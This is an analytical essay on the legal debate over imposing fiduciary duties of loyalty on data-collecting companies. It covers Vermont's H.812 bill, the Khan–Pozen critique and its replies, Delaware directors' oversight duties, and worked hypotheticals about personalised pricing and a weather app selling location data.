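The wording gives the court only modest help. The bill defines the reasonable trusting party as someone whose choices involve "only a reasonable allocation of risks and benefits". That is close to circular, because the court is trying to determine whether the allocation is reasonable. The threshold is uncertain too. In one passage of their commentary, Richards and colleagues give the test as "significantly disproportionate", but their model statute and H.812 omit "significantly", a word that would favor companies.

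### The five specific duties

The "loyalty two-step" combines a general duty, which covers betrayals nobody foresaw, with stricter specific duties that take priority wherever they apply.

The duty on collection allows a company to collect, use or pass on data only if this is strictly necessary and proportionate, either to provide something the user asked for or to serve a "legitimate interest" of the company. A torch app, for example, could not ask for a contact list. The authors took the legitimate-interest exception from European data protection law instead of using a fixed list of permitted purposes, which they expected to go out of date. H.812 defines a legitimate interest as a lawful aim that doesn't conflict with users' best interests, so hard cases under the collection rule still depend on the general duty.

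Personalisation means treating people differently because of what the company knows about them, and the rules for it are more definite. H.812 would ban "cross-context behavioral advertising", which targets people using their activity on other companies' sites and apps. The ban would cover ads that keep showing someone a pair of shoes on other sites after she looks at them once, and "look-alike" advertising, which targets people who resemble a company's existing customers. Unlike many privacy laws, the ban has no exception for users who agree. Other targeted advertisements must not conflict with users' best interests. First-party advertising, in which a company uses data it collected itself to advertise by email or in its own shop, site or app, does not violate the duty of loyalty.

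That allowance favors the largest companies. A small newspaper that relies on income from an advertising network that tracks its readers elsewhere would lose that income, while a retailer with a hundred million customers could still use its own records to advertise in its own app.

Gatekeeping concerns who else gets the data. The company may pass it on only where the rule on collection allows, and only to recipients who sign a contract accepting the same obligations. Users could enforce these contracts themselves, although they never signed them. These contracts achieve much of what Balkin wanted when he said that duties should "run with the data".

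The duty on influencing forbids unfair, deceptive or abusive design. For example, a company may not choose default data settings that favour its own interests over the user's. The duty's language comes from existing American consumer protection and financial law, so lawyers would have some precedents to work with.

Mediation covers services that put people in contact with one another. They must take reasonable steps against bullying, harassment and "addiction-like behaviors", and must offer controls over autoplay, notifications, recommendations and time spent. These controls must start at "the most protective setting". For recommendations based on personal data, that presumably means off, but a limit on time spent has no obvious most protective setting other than zero.

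### Assessments, exemptions and changes from the model

By 1 July 2027, and every two years after that, every covered company would have had to write a "data loyalty assessment" weighing the benefits of its data practices against the risks to users. The public would have seen a summary, and the state's Attorney General could have asked for the whole document. From July 2028, companies using algorithms that posed a serious risk of harm would also have had to assess those algorithms every year.

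Companies apply the loyalty test to themselves in these assessments, and few seem likely to conclude that they are disloyal. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that companies often dilute such procedural duties. The assessments might still be useful in court, because a company that had written down a risk could not easily claim later that it was unaware of it.

H.812 exempts government bodies and small businesses. It also leaves out public information, data that no longer identifies anyone, and most data that employers hold about workers and job applicants. The model statute has the same gap for employment data. The drafters say the gap came from the federal bill they started from, and that they did not mean workers deserve no loyalty.

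For lenders, H.812 is weaker than the model. Both treat a company that complies with certain federal laws, such as the main financial privacy statute, as complying with the "related requirements" of the loyalty act. The model limits this exemption to data that those federal laws govern. H.812 drops the limit, so a bank could argue that the exemption also covers its other data. The bill's list of federal laws includes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit reports. The bill would therefore have done little for a person who wanted loyalty from a lender or an employer.

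Priestley's bill, H.812, has a stricter definition of a small business than the model does. Under both texts, a small business must have average yearly revenue of no more than $41 million, must not be a data broker, and must stay below a limit on the number of people whose data it uses for anything beyond taking payment. That limit is 200,000 people in the model and 2,000 in H.812, so the bill would cover a single shop with 3,000 people on its marketing list. The lower limit makes some sense in Vermont because the model's numbers can be too high for a state of about 650,000 people. For example, the model's definition of a data broker includes any company that earns money from data on more than five million residents it has never dealt with, which is more people than live in Vermont.

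The model and H.812 differ most in enforcement. The model lets users sue, lets courts award them the company's gains as well as their own losses, and makes waivers and compulsory arbitration clauses unenforceable. H.812 treats a violation as an unfair and deceptive act under Vermont's general consumer protection law. It counts every individual as a consumer under that law, presumably so that people could sue, but it has no provision for awarding them the company's gains. It defines arbitration agreements and class-action waivers but never uses either term again, which suggests that a ban was dropped during drafting.

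### One price rise, step by step

Suppose a supermarket chain's app has recorded a customer's shopping for two years. She buys the same coffee every week and never looks at the alternatives. The app infers that she would pay more and raises her price from $9 to $10, while other customers still see $9. Over a year this costs her an extra $52.

Several points are clear from the text of H.812. A large chain is a covered entity. The customer's purchase history is covered data, and so is the inference that she won't switch brands. Her agreement to the app's terms is not a defence. If the app presented the $10 as a special offer, it would break the rule against misleading design. If the chain raised her price because of her race, religion, sex or disability, it would break a separate ban on discrimination.

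Without such facts, the case is harder. The bill forbids companies from charging people more for exercising their privacy rights, but she hasn't exercised any. It also forbids pricing that is "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious", but doesn't define when a price for coffee becomes unreasonable. The rule on collection looks more promising, because the chain can sell her coffee without studying her habits. The chain would have to claim a legitimate interest in earning more from her, and that interest is legitimate only if it doesn't conflict with users' best interests.

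The chain would also rely on the allowance for first-party "advertising or marketing", since business textbooks treat pricing as part of marketing and the price appears in the chain's own app. A court might well reply that setting a price is different from advertising it. But the chain could then raise the price to $10 for everyone and send a $1 coupon to each customer who seemed likely to shop elsewhere. Loyal customers would still pay $10 and the others $9, and the coupons would almost certainly count as first-party marketing.

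If that defence failed, the court would have to apply the general test. The customer's exposure is considerable, since the chain knows her habits in detail and she can't see what anyone else pays. All the benefit of using her data this way goes to the chain. But the test compares benefits with risk, and here the harm is a dollar a week. The bill does not settle whether a completely one-sided gain is "disproportionate" when the harm is this small.

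It also does not settle whether the court should count only the price rise or the whole app. The customer gets nothing from the price rise, but the app also gives her saved shopping lists and perhaps $80 a year in personal discounts on other things. The bill refers to the "processing" that produces the imbalance, which favours the narrower view, but the same processing may produce both a price rise and a discount.

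Other customers have interests too, because the chain might use the extra dollar to cut prices for people who shop around. Richards and colleagues proposed that when users' interests conflict, a company should put the most vulnerable group first. They placed this rule in legislative findings to accompany the statute, and H.812 has no findings. Even with the rule, a court would have to decide whether the regular customers, who may be elderly and have only one shop nearby, are more vulnerable than the bargain hunters, who may be poorer.

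A trustee who used private knowledge of a beneficiary to charge her an extra dollar would have to return it, whether or not the gain was disproportionate. A firm's customer might win a similar claim under H.812, but she would not be certain to.

### The charge of vagueness

Hartzog and Richards say in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022) that vagueness is the most frequent criticism of their proposal. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (2026), Serwin, Richards and colleagues still list it among the objections. The coffee case suggests that the critics have a point, since two competent lawyers could read the same 59 pages and give the chain opposite advice.

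Richards and Hartzog answer that courts have long worked out case by case what open-ended duties require. Negligence law requires reasonable care without defining it, and judges have applied that standard to railways, cars and surgery. Loyalty developed in a similar way. Judges began with a general principle, and their decisions in recurring situations became specific rules, such as the rule against a trustee buying the trust's house. On this view, the five specific duties mean a new statute begins with some rules already in place, and the Attorney General can add more as companies invent new practices.

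They also argue that some uncertainty is useful, because a company that knows exactly what the law allows will go right up to the limit, while one that is unsure will be more cautious.

Historically, judges turned loyalty into rules by deciding cases. That approach is a good one, but it depends on a steady supply of cases. Trust disputes often involve a house or a fortune, so beneficiaries sue, but people don't hire lawyers over $52. Data loyalty would produce enough decisions only if thousands of users could sue together, or if a court could order the company to give up everything it had gained. Many companies' terms of service also send disputes to private arbitration, which creates no precedents. The model statute addresses all of these problems, while H.812 addresses hardly any of them. Without enforcement provisions, the reply to the objection that loyalty is too vague is much weaker.

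The argument that uncertainty is useful works for prices and data sales, where little is lost if companies are too cautious. It is much weaker for the duty on mediation. A social network unsure which features encourage "addiction-like behaviors" might suppress lawful posts to be safe, and it could then challenge the duty under the vagueness rule that the Ninth Circuit applied to California's children's code. That ruling would not have bound courts in Vermont, which is in a different circuit, and H.812 defines best interests, which California's act did not. But the definition depends on the word "disproportionate", which opponents would attack as vague.

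A narrow rule would be a simpler solution for the coffee case. H.812 would have let the Attorney General create new specific duties of loyalty, and one of them could have barred companies from using a customer's purchase history to raise her price. Such a rule would fit in a paragraph, and a court could apply it without weighing anything.

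## Can a company be loyal to its users and its shareholders?

A rule against raising a regular customer's coffee price would cost the supermarket money, and the people who run the supermarket already owe loyalty to its shareholders. Lina Khan and David Pozen based their main objection to information fiduciaries on this conflict in a 2019 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. They argued that a company like Facebook could be loyal to its users only by breaking corporate law or by weakening the new duty until little of it was left.

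The objection that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders combines a legal claim with a financial one. The legal claim is that a duty to users would contradict the duty to shareholders. The financial claim is that a company that depends on targeted advertising has such strong reasons to act against its users that nobody could sensibly call it their fiduciary. The replies answer the legal claim much better than the financial one.

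### What directors already owe

American companies choose the state in which they incorporate, and that state's law governs what directors owe to the company and its shareholders. In 2022, about 68% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, were incorporated in Delaware, according to Serwin and colleagues.

Delaware directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. On the usual reading, they must aim to increase the value of the shares over the long term. They may treat customers or staff generously, but only as a means to that end.

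Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, kept to this view in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). A shareholder in Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that its directors should run the company for investors who own shares in many companies and lose when Meta gains at the expense of the rest of the economy. The directors admitted that they considered only Meta's own value, and said that Delaware law required this. The court agreed and dismissed the suit.

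### Khan and Pozen's argument

Balkin's proposal would add a duty to users. Khan and Pozen warn in *Symposium*, a blog post about their article, that what is good for Facebook's users "will often be bad for shareholders". The article itself, which Tuch quotes at length and then answers in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), gives examples. Facebook does well when people can't stop scrolling, when posts make them angry, and when they get used to having less privacy. A board that put users first would make the site less addictive, play down sensational posts and strengthen privacy, and each change would threaten profits. The directors would have to break their duty to shareholders to respect the duty to users.

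Other fiduciaries also answer to more than one group. A partner in a law firm owes duties to her fellow partners as well as to her clients. Khan and Pozen think the law can manage this by putting the client first, because doctors and lawyers face a much milder conflict than Facebook does. A surgeon paid for each operation has some reason to operate too often, but he can make a good living from operations that people need. Facebook's users pay it nothing. Its paying customers are advertisers, and it earns more from them by collecting more data about its users, so the conflict is central to its business.

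Khan and Pozen considered four ways out:

- The board could simply put users first, but they thought Delaware law did not allow this.
- The board could say that treating users well pays in the long run, but they took Facebook's failure to do so as a sign that its directors didn't believe it.
- Legislators could change corporate law to let directors favour users, but neither Balkin nor Zittrain had asked for that.
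- The duty to users could give way whenever it seriously threatened the value of the company.

They thought Balkin's supporters had in effect settled for the last of these, and doubted that the result would be a fiduciary duty "in any meaningful sense". A diluted duty might still stop a good deal of misconduct, whatever it is called.

Khan and Pozen's critique was influential. Piety, one of the legal scholars who accepted it, agreed in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* that nobody could resolve the conflict and found the proposal's supporters "a bit fuzzy" about how they would try. Some privacy groups began to say they would back the fiduciary approach only if the legislation addressed the critique.

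### Tuch's reply on the law

Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks the legal conflict does not exist. Under Delaware law, directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, while the company owes its shareholders none. Balkin would make the company owe duties to users, so nobody would owe both sets of duties. He argues that Khan and Pozen find a fiduciary with divided loyalties only because they sometimes write as if Facebook owed the directors' duties, and sometimes as if the directors owed Facebook's.

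This is correct, but it doesn't settle much, because a company acts through its directors. A director voting on whether to make the news feed less addictive still has to consider both users and shareholders.

Tuch next argues that directors have far more freedom than Khan and Pozen allow. Their analysis leaves out the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on proper information and for the good of the company. Courts will not overturn a decision that has any rational business purpose. If Facebook's board said that a calmer feed would keep people on the site for more years, no court would second-guess that prediction.

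Shareholders almost never win a case by showing that directors failed to maximise profits. The famous exception is the Michigan case *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends while he expanded the business and cut the price of his cars. He then testified that the company existed to do good for everybody and only incidentally to make money. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, in a dispute about a takeover defence after they had made a similar admission. Directors can apparently treat users well as long as they don't say that shareholders come second.

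The business judgment rule lets directors look after users but doesn't require them to. Tuch's best argument is that a statutory duty to users would. Delaware directors must keep the company within the law, and a director who knowingly has the company break the law is disloyal to it, even if the lawbreaking is profitable. Even Milton Friedman, the economist best known for arguing that a company's job is to increase its profits, said it must stay within "the rules of the game". A statutory duty to users would be one of those rules. Facebook's directors would have to comply with it while pursuing profit, as a chemical company's directors must comply with pollution law. Corporate law would then support the duty to users, because directors who deliberately ignored the duty could be liable to their own company.

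Khan and Pozen's argument would also imply that directors must ignore pollution limits and employment laws, since those cost shareholders money too. Nobody supposes that directors must do so.

Tuch's closest comparison is with finance. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock are Delaware companies, and their directors owe the usual duties to shareholders. Both firms also owe fiduciary duties to the clients whose money they manage. BlackRock managed $8.68 trillion at the end of 2020. After the online toy shop eToys went bankrupt, it sued Goldman, which had handled its stock market flotation, for breach of fiduciary duty. Goldman had much to gain by arguing that its directors' duty to shareholders reduced what it owed to eToys, but it never did so in its briefs. New York's highest court decided in 2005 that Goldman could owe eToys a fiduciary duty, and did not mention the directors' duties either.

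Tuch seems plainly right on the legal claim. Khan and Pozen never describe a lawsuit in which the duty to users would give way to the duty to shareholders, and it is hard to imagine a judge excusing Facebook for breaking a statute because obeying it would have been expensive.

### Balkin's reply

Balkin answered in his 2020 essay that his model is "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders, and that its main purpose is to give companies legal reasons to act in users' interests, according to the abstract reproduced by barnoldlaw. This looks like a change of mind, because Khan and Pozen had reported, after conversations with him, that he assumed lawmakers would have to curtail directors' duties to make his proposal work.

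Tuch thinks such a reform would be unnecessary and might be harmful. He cites corporate scholars who fear that directors who could serve either shareholders or other groups would be harder to hold to account, because a board could excuse poor results by pointing to whichever group had done better.

Tuch's defence works for a duty that the law imposes, but less well for the "grand bargain" of 2016, which companies could have refused. Facebook's directors would have asked whether signing up was good for shareholders, so Khan and Pozen's worry would still have applied. The business judgment rule would have protected the board whether it signed or refused. Balkin's 2020 offer mostly avoids this difficulty, because shareholders would probably want a platform to accept fiduciary duties to keep its legal immunity.

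### The conflict over money

Khan and Pozen also argue that the business model itself is "an insuperable obstacle" to a fiduciary relationship. Tuch answers that the law often creates fiduciary duties because one side is tempted to exploit the other.

Tuch again points to finance, where conflicts of interest are common. Morgan Stanley's head of mergers once joked, "We are all totally conflicted—get used to it." Banks know about their clients' planned takeovers and share sales and could profit from using that knowledge against them, yet they owe fiduciary duties in much of their business. Tuch suspects that bankers' incentives are worse than those at social media companies, because banks often pay people according to the profits they bring in, while some technology workers have publicly opposed their managers. He cites a 2020 walkout at Facebook over its handling of Donald Trump's posts. That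 is weak evidence, since the staff were protesting about content moderation, not the advertising that pays their salaries.

The comparison with finance also leaves out who pays. An asset manager typically charges a percentage of the money it manages, so it earns more when its clients' investments grow. Facebook's earnings aren't tied to its users' interests in this way, although Tuch is right that the two partly overlap, since people who hated the service would leave.

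Personalised advertising gives a rough idea of the size of the conflict. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which an overwhelming majority of Facebook's users did not want it. In 2021 Apple began to require apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Serwin and colleagues recount that Meta told investors the change would cut its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, compared with total revenue of about $118 billion in 2021. Shareholders therefore had a great deal to lose from users being asked a single question. But Meta rebuilt its advertising systems to work with less data about individuals and survived, so a company can evidently bear a large loss of this kind when it has no choice.

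Tuch concedes that a strict duty, especially one that users could not waive, might force companies to give up some income. But he argues that this may be a good thing, and that Khan and Pozen should welcome it, since they want major changes to these businesses. Khan and Pozen would rather limit the platforms' market power directly, and they fear that a fiduciary law would use up the political will to do so.

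Tuch makes another concession, which is more awkward for his side. He would expect strict duties to have forced big changes on financial firms with conflicts of interest, yet their business models have stayed largely intact, and he isn't entirely sure why. He suggests that clients consent to the conflicts, contracts narrow the duties, and often nobody enforces them. If he is right, a company may owe a fiduciary duty for decades and carry on much as before. Richards and Hartzog's version rules out consent as a way around the duty, but someone still has to enforce it.

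The vagueness of loyalty makes this worse. Directors must obey the law, but when good lawyers disagree about whether a practice is disloyal, a board will usually prefer the interpretation that lets the company earn more. The duty to users would then shrink roughly as Khan and Pozen predicted, even if corporate law posed no conflict and nobody argued that shareholders come first. Tuch accepts that supporters of the model need to specify more clearly what the duty covers and how strict it is.

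### Does Delaware law already contain a duty of data loyalty?

In a 2026 article, Andy Serwin (a partner at the law firm DLA Piper), Richards, Hartzog and Ryan Durrie argue that corporate law supports data loyalty rather than obstructing it, because Delaware directors already owe such a duty, whatever legislators decide. They reason that directors must oversee the most serious risks to their company, and that many companies now depend so heavily on personal data that losing access to it would cripple them. Directors of those companies must therefore oversee the data too.

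The argument rests on *Caremark* (1996), a Court of Chancery decision about directors who fail to supervise. Directors can breach their duties by never setting up a system to bring serious problems to the board's attention, or by ignoring the warnings ("red flags") that the system produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly outbreak of listeria in ice cream, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to a company's "central compliance risks", which for an ice cream maker include food safety. Shareholders who bring these claims must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job and were not merely careless.

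Serwin and colleagues discuss two suits that followed hacking attacks. In one, *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), shareholders sued the directors of the hotel group Marriott, which had bought another chain with weak computer security, kept using its systems, and later disclosed a large data breach. The shareholders said that the board had failed to check the systems before the purchase and had then ignored warning signs. The court dismissed the case because the directors had responded to the warnings, and their failure to fix the problem did not amount to bad faith. The judge remarked, however, that cybersecurity had increasingly become a central compliance risk that boards should monitor.

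*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) arose from the cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds. The court dismissed this case too, because the shareholders had not identified any binding legal rule ("positive law") that the company had broken, and their allegations did not suggest that the directors had acted in bad faith. The judge agreed that good boards consider cybersecurity risks to customers, but falling short of good practice does not make a director liable. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

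The third case, *Ontario Provincial Council v. Walton* (2023), concerned Walmart's handling of prescription opioids. The judge listed signs that a risk is central to a company, such as policies that call the matter a priority or boasts of being good at it. Serwin and colleagues note that technology companies constantly describe privacy in these terms. They also report the judge's aside that cybersecurity might someday be a central risk. They say the directors won because the shareholders sued too late, but this appears to be a mistake, since the claims went ahead and the defendants settled in 2024.

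No Delaware court has recognised a duty of data loyalty, as Serwin and colleagues acknowledge. They alternate between saying that the duty already exists and saying that there is a "colorable claim" for it, meaning an argument that a court would take seriously. The cautious wording fits the cases better. Judges have suggested that a board which made no effort at all to protect its data might be liable, but they have said little about how a company may use the data it has protected.

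Directors would also owe this duty to the company, not to users. If an app lawfully sold its users' location records at a large profit, users might feel betrayed, but the directors would have been loyal to the company. If the sale hurt the company, shareholders would sue on its behalf, and any damages would go to the company. Keeping hackers out is a poor test of loyalty to users, because the company and its users both want that.

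Serwin and colleagues accept that their duty differs from the one Richards and Hartzog want legislators to enact. They think it would still help users, because directors would have to consider the risk that a profitable use of data might soon become illegal. A prudent board might respond by collecting less data, but it could equally hire lobbyists to stop the new law. Serwin and colleagues also hope their example will reassure legislators who have heard from technology lobbyists that data loyalty is radical. The example shows that courts can work with a duty of loyalty, but lobbyists probably find loyalty to the company less alarming than loyalty to its customers.

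Directors' oversight duties would matter more if a legislature required companies to be loyal to their users. The SolarWinds shareholders' suit failed partly because the company had broken no positive law, and a data loyalty statute would be positive law. Directors who knew that the company was breaking it and did nothing could be liable, as Tuch argues. Shareholders would still have to prove that the directors knew. That might be possible if the company had ignored a flat ban, such as the one in Vermont's H.812 on advertising that follows people across other companies' sites. It would be much harder if the case depended only on whether the company's share of the benefits was "disproportionate".

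## Would the duty reach the main harms of the data economy?

A duty of loyalty could survive a First Amendment challenge, give courts workable rules and fit with directors' duties to shareholders, yet still leave most of the data economy's harms unaddressed. Several scholars argued this in a 2019 symposium on the LPE Project's law and political economy blog. Khan and Pozen introduced the symposium, and most of the other contributors shared their doubts about Balkin's idea, though for different reasons.

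### Market power

Khan and Pozen trace many of the harms to Facebook's market dominance and its reliance on targeted advertising, more than to disloyal handling of data. In a passage that Tuch quotes, they thought the fiduciary model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms. James Grimmelmann, in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, gives the example of a local property-listing service, where estate agents post their houses because it is convenient for everyone to use one directory. The service could treat everybody's data impeccably and still have no rival.

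Balkin's proposal could be worthwhile even if it left some harms untouched, just as seat belts are useful though they don't prevent drunk driving. Khan and Pozen make a more damaging claim, that fiduciary duties would crowd out the remedies they prefer. Reformers could impose the duties or attack the platforms' dominance, but "very likely we cannot do both", they wrote in a draft that the Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies* quotes.

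Khan and Pozen worried partly about legitimacy. A law that put Facebook alongside doctors would suggest that the company deserves its position as long as it behaves, and people might stop asking whether any company should hold so much data. They feared "an enervating complacency" about the platforms' power. Their other worry was political. Pozen told Fitch, who interviewed him about the article, that the fiduciary idea appeals to people because it is light-touch and open-ended, whereas structural reforms make regulators confront hard trade-offs and upset powerful companies. Mark Zuckerberg had expressed interest in the idea, and Pozen thought this alone should give pause to anyone who wanted to keep open the option of breaking up Facebook.

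He and Khan would start from different analogies. If large platforms resemble railways or power companies, the law could make them serve everyone on equal terms, keep them out of certain lines of business, or set up public alternatives. If large collections of personal data resemble pollution, the law could tax companies for collecting and keeping the data, and make them pay for "spills". The pollution analogy has an advantage over Balkin's because a factory is responsible for its smoke whether or not the people downwind ever trusted it.

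Balkin replied in 2020 that the fiduciary model is no substitute for antitrust law and that reformers need both, according to the abstract on barnoldlaw. He also warned that competition policy alone might make some threats to privacy worse. If a court split Facebook into three companies that all depended on targeted advertising, they would compete for the same advertisers, and each would have a reason to extract more from its users' data. Ormerod, in *Disciplining Mechanisms*, also finds that the two kinds of reform can conflict, and adds that privacy rules tend to benefit the largest companies.

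Balkin's demand that platforms open up to other applications is an example of how the two might work together. Opening up would make it easier for users to leave, and the other applications would also have to accept fiduciary duties. Without those duties, opening up a platform can leak data. Richards and colleagues cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data from some 50 million Facebook profiles, to show what loose access rules allow.

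This answers the charge that the two reforms are incompatible, and Pozen concedes that they could be combined in theory. His objection is about practical politics, and nobody can settle it by argument because it depends on what legislators would do after passing such a law. The worry seems strongest for the voluntary grand bargain of 2016 and weaker for a statute that technology companies would fight. Ormerod's point about large companies is harder to dismiss, because the allowance for first-party advertising in Vermont's H.812 would have favored them.

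### Companies that people never chose

Harold Feld thinks the duty would cover too few companies. In a piece for the LPE Project, he argued that fiduciary relationships are exceptional and arise from a special relationship between someone who provides a service and someone who receives it. Even if Google and Facebook qualify, cars, thermostats and children's toys now collect personal information too. Cable companies record what their customers watch, and the retailer Target can work out from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant. Data brokers buy this kind of information and assemble it into profiles of people who have never heard of them. Feld saw no special relationship in these cases. The California Consumer Privacy Act, an ordinary privacy statute passed in 2018, applies to all these businesses.

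The objection is strong against a duty that judges would develop from existing fiduciary law, but much weaker against Richards and Hartzog's statute. The statute would cover Target and the toy maker because their customers entrust them with data, even if they give it little thought, but brokers remain the difficult case.

In a passage from his 2004 book that he reproduces on TeachPrivacy, Solove called it a "significant expansion" to make fiduciaries of companies that gather people's data without dealing with them, because people entrust nothing to those companies. He favored it anyway, because courts also look at inequalities of power and knowledge, and those are extreme here. But if inequality is enough without trust, a great many institutions become fiduciaries, including any that know a lot about people who know little about them. Solove accepts much of this, and would include government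 agencies, schools and hospitals.

### A weather app sells its users' locations

Suppose a free weather app with a million users records the position of each phone every few minutes and sells the records to a broker. One woman's phone is at the same house every night and at an addiction clinic every Tuesday morning. The broker sells this information to a company that vets tenants, and a landlord turns her down.

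Under Balkin's original theory, a court would first have to decide whether the weather app invites the kind of trust that makes a company a fiduciary. It might well say no, since nobody relies on a weather forecast as they rely on a doctor. If the app did qualify, selling the user's location would clearly betray her, because she shared it to find out whether it would rain and the company helped someone use it against her. The company would probably argue that she accepted its terms, and Balkin has not said how far users can waive the duty.

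The duty would be harder to apply to the broker. Balkin's duties "run with the data", so the app must not sell to a buyer that has not accepted them. If the app sold anyway, the broker would hold her records without having agreed to any duties.

Solove thinks an existing doctrine could help. People who knowingly help a fiduciary commit a breach of trust are also liable. In *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), a federal court in Ohio applied this doctrine to an insurance company that had induced a doctor to betray a patient's confidences. A broker that asked the weather app for clinic visits, knowing the app owed its users loyalty, would be in a similar position. The difficulty would be proving what the broker knew. If the records passed through three middlemen, the last one could say it had assumed the users agreed.

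Balkin's 2020 version, which protects anyone whose data a company collects, would cover the broker. But he proposed to enforce it by giving platforms immunity for what their users post only if they accept the duty. A broker that hosts no user posts doesn't need the immunity and would lose nothing by refusing, so legislators would have to impose the duty on brokers directly.

The data loyalty statute handles the app much better. It applies because she entrusted the app with her data, whether or not she trusted it deeply. The app needs her approximate location for a forecast, but it doesn't need to keep or sell a record of where she has been. Her consent is no defense, and earning money from the sale isn't a legitimate interest if the sale is disloyal. Richards and colleagues regard unrestricted sales to brokers as disloyal because such sales expose people to stalking, fraud and manipulation.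 This case is far easier than the extra dollar for coffee, since the risks are serious and she gets only a forecast that the app could have provided without the sale.

An app willing to sell data illegally may also ignore the statute's requirement to bind the buyer by contract. The user could then sue the app, but she would have no loyalty claim against the broker, because she entrusted nothing to it. If the app were small enough to be exempt, she might have no claim against the app either.

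Richards and colleagues concede this gap but point out that many brokers depend on data from companies that people do deal with, so cutting off that supply would shrink the trade. That seems right for apps and advertising. They cite a 2022 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, which found that companies track and share American internet users' online behavior and locations 107 trillion times a year. The ban on advertising that follows people between companies would remove much of the reason for this tracking and sharing.

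A duty of loyalty would not affect a broker that collected its own location data, for example by photographing number plates from the roadside, because passing drivers have entrusted nothing to it. A law that prohibited the sale of people's detailed movements would cover the camera, the broker and the app, whether or not people had trusted the company involved. Richards and colleagues consider such bans compatible with loyalty. They compare a company barred from collecting location data to Ulysses tied to the mast, since in some situations merely having the data would make betrayal inevitable. But the comparison only fits a company that people already trusted. For the roadside camera, Feld's conclusion looks correct, and legislators should treat fiduciary law as a source of ideas without accepting its limits.

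### Harm to people who shared nothing

The weather app's records would also affect people who never installed it. With data from a million phones, the broker might find that tenants who work irregular night shifts and live in certain streets tend to miss rent payments. The tenant-vetting company could then mark down the woman's neighbor because he fits the pattern, even though he doesn't own a smartphone and nobody disclosed anything about him.

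Viljoen, in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), argues that cases like the neighbor's are close to the center of the data business. She says powerful technology companies use data mainly to learn about populations, and what they learn about any one person matters less. In a shorter essay for the LPE Project, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she imagines agreeing to let Google collect her data, with perfect consent and even for a wage. Google learns that she is a woman, a millennial, a cat lover and someone who lets her phone battery die. It can then use these facts to build profiles and apply them to other people in the same groups, who did not consent.

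According to the Jotwell review, Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relationship between a user and a company from the "horizontal" relationships among people who share traits. Someone who uploads a photo of a new dog to Instagram, for example, enters a vertical relationship with Instagram's owner. Privacy law has mostly dealt with vertical relationships. A fiduciary duty owed to each user would regulate them more strictly but would not address horizontal ones.

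Balkin agrees about the facts. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he wrote that the more companies know about their users, the more they know about anyone who resembles them, and that "we are all constantly informing" on our friends, our relatives and everyone else. Even his extended duty might not help the neighbor, because the broker collected no data from the neighbor and only applied a guess to him.

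One criticism that Hartzog and Richards list is that their proposal is "overly individualistic." They answer that loyalty can also protect groups whose members are vulnerable in the same way. In their scheme, lawmakers would define "best interests" to include the collective good, according to The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* (2022). They also argue that one person's decision to accept a privacy policy cannot account for damage to civil rights or democracy.

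Reading "best interests" collectively helps the duty reach harms spread across many users. If a social network promotes angry posts because they keep people scrolling, no single user could show what she lost when politics became nastier. Under the model statute, a court could add up the small risks to all users, including the damage to public debate, and weigh the total against what the company earns.

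But the model statute counts only the risk "posed to the trusting parties", so it leaves out harm to people who aren't the company's users. Consider a car insurer that offers a discount to drivers who let its app track them. Careful drivers sign up and save money. The insurer then assumes that anyone who refuses has something to hide, and charges them more. Its users may all be better off, and the people it harms aren't trusting parties because they gave the app no data. Loyalty can even make this worse, since being loyal to some people often means favoring them over others, as a landlord's lawyer favors the landlord over the tenants.

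A strict duty of loyalty could also block uses of data that benefit society, which Viljoen is concerned with too. A water company's records might help a city plan for drought without doing much for any particular household. A trustee's duty to act only for the beneficiary would forbid this use. Richards and Hartzog's looser standard would probably allow it if the risk to households was small. Neither standard settles how much a household should put up with for the city's sake, and Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide such questions.

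Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, goes further in *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions* and doubts that the fiduciary idea can work at the scale of platforms at all. Doctors, lawyers and priests deal at a human pace with people they can get to know, while platforms act automatically, in real time and on enormous numbers of people. Cohen argues that Balkin's proposal ignores these differences, which she says are what makes platforms dangerous. She thinks reformers of all kinds are nostalgic for the law of an earlier century, and she criticizes Khan's remedies too. She argues that antitrust law concentrates on size and has little to offer on personalization, and that public utility rules were designed to control prices and access.

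Hartzog and Richards have partly abandoned the personal encounter that Cohen describes, since they judge a company by the interests of a reasonable user, whom it need not know. Speed remains a problem for their general duty. Engineers can build a system that makes a billion decisions a day without using data from other companies' sites, but they can't easily build one that checks whether each decision gives the company a "disproportionate" benefit.

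### Services with many kinds of user

Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, views the idea more favorably than most of the symposium's contributors do. He thinks fiduciary principles suit the data that platforms hold. He thinks they also partly suit recommendations, because people need to be able to trust advice from someone who knows far more than they do.

Platforms have a financial interest in almost all of their recommendations. Spotify has different licensing deals with different music companies. Google's paid results compete for attention with its unpaid ones, and each post that Facebook shows affects how long people keep scrolling. A strict rule against conflicts of interest would end most recommendations, while a rule that excused any conflict mentioned in the small print would achieve nothing. Grimmelmann proposes an honesty test for search engines, which a search company fails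 if it returns results other than those it believes its users will find most relevant.

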